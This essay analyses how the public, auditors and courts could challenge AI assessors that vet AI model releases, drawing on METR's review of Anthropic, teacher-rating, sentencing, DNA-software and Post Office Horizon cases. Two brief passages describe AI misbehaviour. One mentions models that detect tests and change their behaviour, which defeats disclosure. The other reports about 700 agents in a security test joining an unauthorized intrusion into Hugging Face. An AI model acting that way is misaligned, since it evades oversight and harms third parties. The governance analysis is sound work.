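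thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who compared her colleagues' published report with Anthropic's safety policy. It looked to her as if the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". She could make this argument publicly because Anthropic had published the threshold, whatever details of the evidence it withheld.

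An outside reviewer can also tell the public that a developer's reasoning is poor. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the AI research part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey on the use of the model provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

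*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a design in which a funding agency uses AI to score proposals but keeps the model and scoring rules secret. An outside auditor receives technical records for verifying the evaluation and also handles applicants' appeals. A regulator could use similar records to prove that the approved AI assessor had read a developer's file, without giving the developer a copy of the assessor to practise on. The records could not show that the assessor had judged the file well, so the auditor would also need to test the assessor.

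All of these arrangements assume that the qualified body can understand what it sees. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and rates the American regulation of AI medical devices highly for accountability. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can still assess the mostly narrow systems they review, and the agency publishes summaries of its decisions and can order a recall. Disclosure works less well for the most advanced models, because even full access to a model's internal values and training records is not enough if the model detects tests and changes its behaviour. Rost made all the ratings himself, and his cases with the most capable systems also tend to have weaker institutions, so he cannot tell whether the capability or the institutions cause the problems.

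A qualified body can therefore examine transcripts and trade secrets on the public's behalf, as long as it is able to judge them. It can't replace the public entirely, because citizens need some grounds for trusting it. They should at least know who chose the body, what it was not allowed to see, and which rules it applied.

### Who appoints and pays

Anthropic invited METR to carry out its study. McCandlish says that METR was completely free to form its own conclusions, and METR's critical review in May suggests that it uses that freedom. But an evaluator that depends on invitations has a reason to avoid annoying the company, even if nobody mentions it.

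Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships with developers and observe a cooling-off period when moving between the industry and auditing. They also propose standard contracts to stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor. If a developer could take a dangerous model to five independent assessors, each of which wrongly clears 10% of such models, it would have a 41% chance of getting the model cleared by at least one. Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit body to oversee auditors using government-approved standards, with the power to revoke their accreditation. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

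They also want each audit to state how much confidence it can support, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly describe a particular system. AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for advanced AI in general. AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

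This scale is useful to a regulator that suspects a developer of leaving its worst test results out of the file. A right to run new tests might raise the level of assurance, but a more accurate AI assessor would not.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish authority over an evaluation's design, which includes choosing the metrics and automated scorers, from authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computing power, data, funding and access to models. They studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by an international network of AI safety institutes. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for one of these tests, but there is no record of it running any models. The table shows the four combinations of design and infrastructure authority, with an equivalent for the regulator in the last column.

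| Name | Who controls the design | Who controls the infrastructure | What it would mean for the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mostly others | Others | It contributes test cases to the developer's own evaluation |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others | It writes the assessor's instructions, but the developer hosts the assessor and can withdraw it |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | It runs a grader that the developer designed |
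| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | It designs and runs its own assessor, but has too little money to test every model |

In the African projects, evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure were at most partly independent. The sample is small and covers only projects with enough public documentation. Still, the finding applies directly to AI assessors, because a regulator would probably rent one from a company. If that company also develops the system being assessed, or can change the assessor's model without notice, the regulator has only limited control even if it writes the instructions.

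### Could an AI system be the auditor?

The plan California published on 16 November relies on licensed private verifiers. A verifier might well have an AI system do most of the reading, and a law could in principle license the system itself.

The safeguards that Brundage and colleagues propose would make little sense for software. An AI system has no career, so a cooling-off period would not apply to it, and revoking its accreditation would penalize only its supplier. It would also have difficulty meeting the definition of independence that Adan and colleagues use, which requires evaluators to be able to repeat their tests and sustain their work over time. An AI system can easily repeat a test, but its supplier decides whether it will still be running next year. The licence should therefore go to an organization whose staff can be held accountable for the result.

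AI could still do much of an auditor's work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible and to monitor fast-changing systems continuously. They also suggest using AI to summarize or analyse information that is too sensitive for a company to share directly. The human auditors would then depend on an AI system's account of evidence they had never seen, so the company should not supply that system. To check the summaries, a few auditors could compare them with a random sample of the original documents, which they would read on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

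The law could also require licensed auditors to register each AI assessor they use, with its version, instructions and measured error rates. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's findings should lapse when their assumptions stop being true. If the same rule applied to registration, a supplier's update to the model would suspend the registration until somebody had tested the new version.

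## Court cases and experiments on challenging a machine's assessment

A register of AI assessors would show a developer which version assessed its model, but it would not give the developer, or anyone worried about the model's release, a way to dispute the result. Courts have had to work out what a fair dispute requires in cases about simpler systems, including a formula for rating teachers and accounting software that wrongly showed money missing from post offices.

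### A score that teachers could not check

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated teachers partly by "value-added" scores, which compared the growth in their students' test results with the average across Texas. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with secret software. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that the school district had made low scores a reason for not renewing contracts. The school district had also aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

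The rating depended on a simple ratio:

index = value-added score / standard error

Teachers with an index below −2 fell into the lowest of five categories. An expert witness for the teachers saw no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99, but those values put teachers in different categories.

Texas law gave teachers facing dismissal a hearing, a representative, and the chance to cross-examine witnesses and present evidence. But they could not see the software or most of the data behind their scores. The district didn't have the software either, and it neither checked the scores nor paid anyone to do so. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still failed to reproduce the scores.

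The district also refused to correct individual scores. It told teachers that changing one teacher's data would mean paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's results. The judge concluded that a teacher would need the data behind every score to be sure her own was correct.

The Houston judge relied on a 1982 ruling about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The controllers knew the general testing method and could cross-examine the laboratory's director, but the laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, so they could not have them retested. The appeals court held that this denied them a fair hearing. The Houston judge thought teachers likewise needed a chance to test their scores themselves. He accepted that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but the district could not then use the secret scores to dismiss people.

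The ruling only allowed this claim to go to trial, and the two sides settled before trial. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge. The district also paid $237,000 in legal costs.

The teachers had a good claim to check how their scores were calculated, but they lost their argument that the scores were a bad measure of teaching, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". A similar limit would make appeals against an AI assessor nearly useless, because a developer or a worried citizen will usually want to argue that the assessor misjudged the evidence, not that the regulator ran it incorrectly.

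### A sentence that would have been the same anyway

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car during a shooting, which he denied. His pre-sentence report included results from COMPAS, a program that compares information about a defendant with data on other offenders and scores the risk of reoffending from one to ten. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the assessment when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

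Loomis argued that he could not challenge his COMPAS scores because the method was secret. His expert testified that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the developer had not designed the program for sentencing. The pre-sentence report also included a warning against using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone.

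In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously upheld Loomis's sentence. The sentencing judge had given other reasons for it and said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. But the court restricted future use of the scores. Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* reports that officials must now warn judges that the method is secret, that nobody has validated it in Wisconsin, and that some studies question whether it disproportionately rates black offenders as high risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017.

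*Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article, treats the decision as a failure to protect Loomis's rights. The weakest part of the court's reasoning is the claim that the scores made no difference. The judge said he had used them to corroborate his own findings. If corroboration made him more confident, a wrong score could have done harm, and if it didn't, he had no reason to consult the scores. He said he would have reached the same result without them only after Loomis had complained, and nobody else could check whether that was true.

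The Houston school district tried a similar defence, calling the value-added score just "one factor" in a hearing. The judge rejected this because the district's own targets showed how much the score mattered. A regulator could make such claims easier to check by having officials record a provisional decision before they open the AI assessor's report. An appeal body could then see whether the report had changed their minds.

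### Permission to read the code

In 2017, prosecutors in New Jersey charged Corey Pickett with murder after a shooting in Jersey City. They wanted to use TrueAllele, a program that estimates whose DNA is in a very small or mixed sample. Pickett's lawyers asked for its source code so that an independent expert could look for errors. The developer refused, and the trial court sided with the developer.

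The appeals court reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Cyberlaw Clinic's *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021) explains that the expert could examine the code before the hearing on whether to admit the DNA evidence. The court wrote that "fundamental due process and fairness demand access", as quoted in Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*. Pickett's lawyers could now look for reasons to exclude the evidence, though it had not yet been thrown out.

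Reviewing a program's full source code is expensive. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, according to CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Pickett*, and the developer testified that a few dozen lines could take hours to decipher. At ten lines an hour, reading all of it would take 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. An expert would presumably concentrate on the riskiest parts, but most defendants could not afford even that.

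Source code would also reveal less about an AI assessor built on a language model, because most of the model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that nobody can read as a set of rules. A challenger would learn more from the equivalent of the air traffic controllers' samples: the developer's file, the assessor's exact instructions, and a chance to rerun the assessor with parts of the file changed. The regulator could allow these reruns on its own computers after making a decision, so that no developer gets a copy of the assessor to practise on.

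### A computer presumed to be right

The British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in 1999. When Horizon recorded a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. Over the next 16 years, courts in the United Kingdom convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data.

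English law once required anyone who relied on computer evidence to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament abolished this requirement in 1999 on the Law Commission's advice. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence that it had not. The presumption was especially hard on subpostmasters because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults. The Post Office also brought most of the prosecutions itself, so the prosecutor usually controlled much of the evidence that defendants could see.

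A group of 555 claimants, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, got those records examined in a civil case. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in May 2024 Parliament passed an act that quashed hundreds more. The presumption still applied in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it.

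If a law presumed that an AI assessor's report was correct, objectors would be in much the same position as the subpostmasters. A fairer rule would apply the presumption only after the regulator had shown how often the assessor was wrong and had let objectors test the assessor.

| Case | Who could challenge | What they could inspect | Who could overturn the result | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
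| Houston | Individual teachers, and later their union | General explanations and lists of their students | The school board or a court | The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not test |
| Loomis | The defendant | His scores and the answers behind them, but not the method | The sentencing judge or a higher court | The sentence stood, with new warnings for future cases |
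| Pickett | The defendant | The source code, after an appeal | The trial judge, by excluding the evidence | The case went back to the trial court |
| Horizon | Individual defendants, and later 555 claimants | Very little until the civil case | The courts, and finally Parliament | Many convictions stood for over a decade |

### What a second look needs

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) describes contestation as "a credible second look". Abiri argues that people need an easy way to file a challenge, an impartial body to hear it, and a remedy that corrects the decision. If the decision exposed a bad rule, the remedy should change the rule too. Deadlines should be short and published, and a challenge should not be refused automatically if the reviewers miss one. The reviewers must have a right to see the relevant records, including technical material about the system, and the company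 under review must not be able to choose which cases the reviewers hear.

The Houston teachers could complain to a hearing officer, but the officer was no better able to check a score than they were. Their case suggests that Abiri's right of access should cover challengers as well as reviewers, since a reviewer is unlikely to find an error that nobody can point to. The Horizon case is a good argument for another of Abiri's proposals, a public register of appeals and their outcomes. A subpostmaster who blamed the computer sounded like someone making excuses, but a register would have shown that hundreds were saying the same thing, which would have been hard to dismiss.

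The reviewers must also avoid adopting the machine's confidence as their own. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, argues that courts should give an expert's claim only the weight that the expert's known reliability supports, however sure the expert is. In one of his examples, the English murder trial of Dallagher, a witness said he was "absolutely convinced" that the defendant's ear had made a mark on the victim's window. The judge told the jurors that they could convict on this evidence alone if they were sure it was correct. DNA from the mark later turned out to be someone else's. The jurors had no way of knowing how often ear-print experts were right, so the witness's certainty was weak evidence.

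In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes "deference to audit", under which courts would defer to government agencies only if the agencies had audited their AI tools against set standards. One audit can support thousands of decisions, so it takes much less work than examining each decision from the beginning. But even a well-audited formula would give a teacher the wrong score if someone entered the wrong test results. Audits could reasonably limit how often courts reopen the general question of whether an assessor is reliable, as long as people can still dispute particular verdicts.

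### Registers and rights

Canada's government published a register of its AI systems in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies. The entries describe what each system does, who built it and what data it uses. They give much less detail about the training of the people who operate the systems, their discretion, or how they handle uncertainty. Das and colleagues conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability". Someone who finds a system in the register will not necessarily learn how to challenge it. The study examined the register and not the systems, so people may still have rights of appeal under other laws.

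*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in North Carolina. A state document tells agencies to notify people who may be affected by AI, but it also says that it creates no enforceable right, so a person whom an agency fails to notify has no grounds to sue. The researchers interviewed nine members of the state's AI council and compared 49 policy documents from 19 states. They suggest asking of any AI policy who is affected, what harm the government tracks, where people can complain, and who has the authority to correct a mistake. Canada's register mostly helps answer the first two questions.

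Governments can also withdraw rights to learn about AI decisions. Gaikwad and colleagues report that a 2024 policy required American federal agencies to tell people when AI was used and let them opt out. The policy that replaced it in April 2025 kept appeals and human oversight but dropped both requirements. People who don't know that a machine was involved can make little use of a right to appeal.

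### Who may object to a release?

The teachers, Loomis and Pickett all knew that the machine's output concerned them. A favourable safety report on an AI model slightly raises the risk for millions of people without singling out any of them. They would find it hard to bring a case in American federal court, because a plaintiff must usually show a concrete injury of her own, which a developer whose model is refused can easily do.

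Suppose a law requires the regulator to follow its AI assessor's decisions, and the assessor is right nine times in ten. As before, 20 of every 100 models are dangerous, so the assessor clears two dangerous models and refuses eight safe ones. Suppose also that everyone who is allowed to appeal does so, and that a separate review body decides each appeal afresh. The review body is also right nine times in ten, and its errors are independent of the assessor's. In the last column, a dangerous release counts as fifty times as bad as a needless refusal.

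| Who can appeal | Dangerous models released | Safe models refused | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 8 | 108 |
| Developers, against refusals | 3.8 | 0.8 | 190.8 |
| The public, against releases | 0.2 | 15.2 | 25.2 |
| Both | 2 | 8 | 108 |

Allowing only developers to appeal nearly doubles the number of dangerous releases, because the review body wrongly clears some models that the assessor had rightly refused. This is the worst arrangement in the table on the officials' values, though it would be the best if refusing a safe model were as bad as releasing a dangerous one. Allowing both kinds of appeal gains nothing here, because the second verdict replaces the first. The review body could do better by weighing the assessor's verdict as evidence.

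The Houston case offers a partial solution. The judge let the union seek an injunction before any particular dismissal, because its members faced a realistic danger of losing their jobs. The union could also gather documents and pay for experts, which few teachers could have done alone. But the union represented identifiable people and could name 12 members whose contracts the district had moved to end over low scores.

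The victims of an AI model may be identifiable only after it has done damage. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, about 700 AI agents in an OpenAI security test joined an unauthorized intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had an obvious complaint after the intrusion, but a month earlier it would have been one of many companies facing a small extra risk.

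A law on AI releases would therefore have to say who may object on the public's behalf. It could create a public advocate with a budget for experts and give standing to accredited research groups. Rivals might use the right to object to delay each other's products. Setting a short deadline and requiring objectors to identify a specific flaw in the assessment would limit this, though they can only identify flaws if they have seen the evidence.

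### Could the challenger use a rival AI?

A research group with standing would still have to read thousands of transcripts. Caputo expects AI to let courts, legislators and the public query large government records much more cheaply. A rival AI assessor could read the transcripts for the challenger, provided it had the same file as the original assessor. Without that file, it would be no better off than the Houston teachers' expert.

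A rival assessor's most useful output would be a specific claim that a person can check, for example that the first assessor missed a stolen password in transcript 412. A contrary verdict alone is weaker evidence. Törnberg proposes choosing evaluators from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each one's judgment before giving it the others'.

Because two AI systems may miss the same fault, the review body should let people challenge a favourable report without a supporting report from another system. It should also require challengers to disclose every assessor they tried, so that they cannot present only the most alarming report.

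### Do people overrule a wrong machine?

Human review helps only if the reviewer is willing and able to disagree. The students who tested a shopping assistant rarely overruled the AI agent that classified its failures, but nobody knew how often that agent was wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a clearer test, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

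| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the best group misrated more than half of the scans with bad suggestions. These figures don't measure how well the radiologists would have rated the same scans without a suggestion.

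*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the first two with 605 and 904 participants and the third with 1,345 civil servants. The experiments found no sign that people followed advice more when it came from an algorithm than when the same advice came from a human expert. In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the human expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a recent scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits had made them more careful. The results are evidence against the idea that people defer more to machines than to human experts, but people may defer too much to both.

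A clear explanation does not always help reviewers notice mistakes. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) cites experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people estimated apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. An official who receives a long explanation from an AI assessor could have the same difficulty.

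Reviewers who disagree more often will also overrule some correct verdicts. If an assessor is right 90% of the time and a reviewer catches 45% of its errors, the reviewer does more harm than good by overturning more than 5% of the correct verdicts, counting all mistakes equally:

0.1 × 0.45 = 0.9 × 0.05

This seems to be a common problem. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A review body should therefore measure both kinds of mistake by secretly including cases with known answers. It could also try having reviewers reach their own view before they see the assessor's verdict, which would make it harder to simply go along with it.

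### What surveys of acceptance can show

Surveys have also measured whether the public approves of decisions by machine. In 2018, the Pew Research Center asked 4,594 American adults about several uses of algorithms, and 56% thought it unacceptable to use automated risk scores in parole decisions, a use similar to the one Wisconsin's highest court had allowed two years earlier. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, asked 572 people to judge different ways of making EU policy. Respondents rated decisions by algorithms alone as the least legitimate. They rated decisions that combined algorithms with politicians about the same as existing arrangements on the quality of the process and its results, but thought existing arrangements gave citizens more of a say.

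Both surveys are older than today's AI systems, and neither asked about one AI system judging another. But they suggest that people object less to machines when politicians stay involved. A regulator might therefore win acceptance for an AI assessor by having an official sign its reports, whether or not the official could detect a mistake.

Abiri cites a study in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang showing that public acceptance can be misleading. Telling people that a policy followed legal forms made it seem more legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship and the law offered no guaranteed rights or independent courts. Signs of fair treatment, such as a chance to be heard, had a larger effect. Gaikwad and colleagues see a similar risk in American states, where publishing lists of AI systems may build public trust before anyone has a binding way to challenge the systems. They call this "legitimacy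 before protection" and present it as a prediction to test.

Acceptance is still worth measuring, because if most people reject a regulator's decisions, they may know about a problem that officials have missed, such as an appeal process that is too expensive to use. Low trust could also mean that people have misunderstood a good system, so officials would need to ask why they object. High trust is harder to interpret. Researchers could describe the same AI assessor to two groups, telling one that appeals sometimes succeed and the other that none ever has. If both groups trusted the assessor equally, their trust would not be evidence that people could challenge its verdicts.
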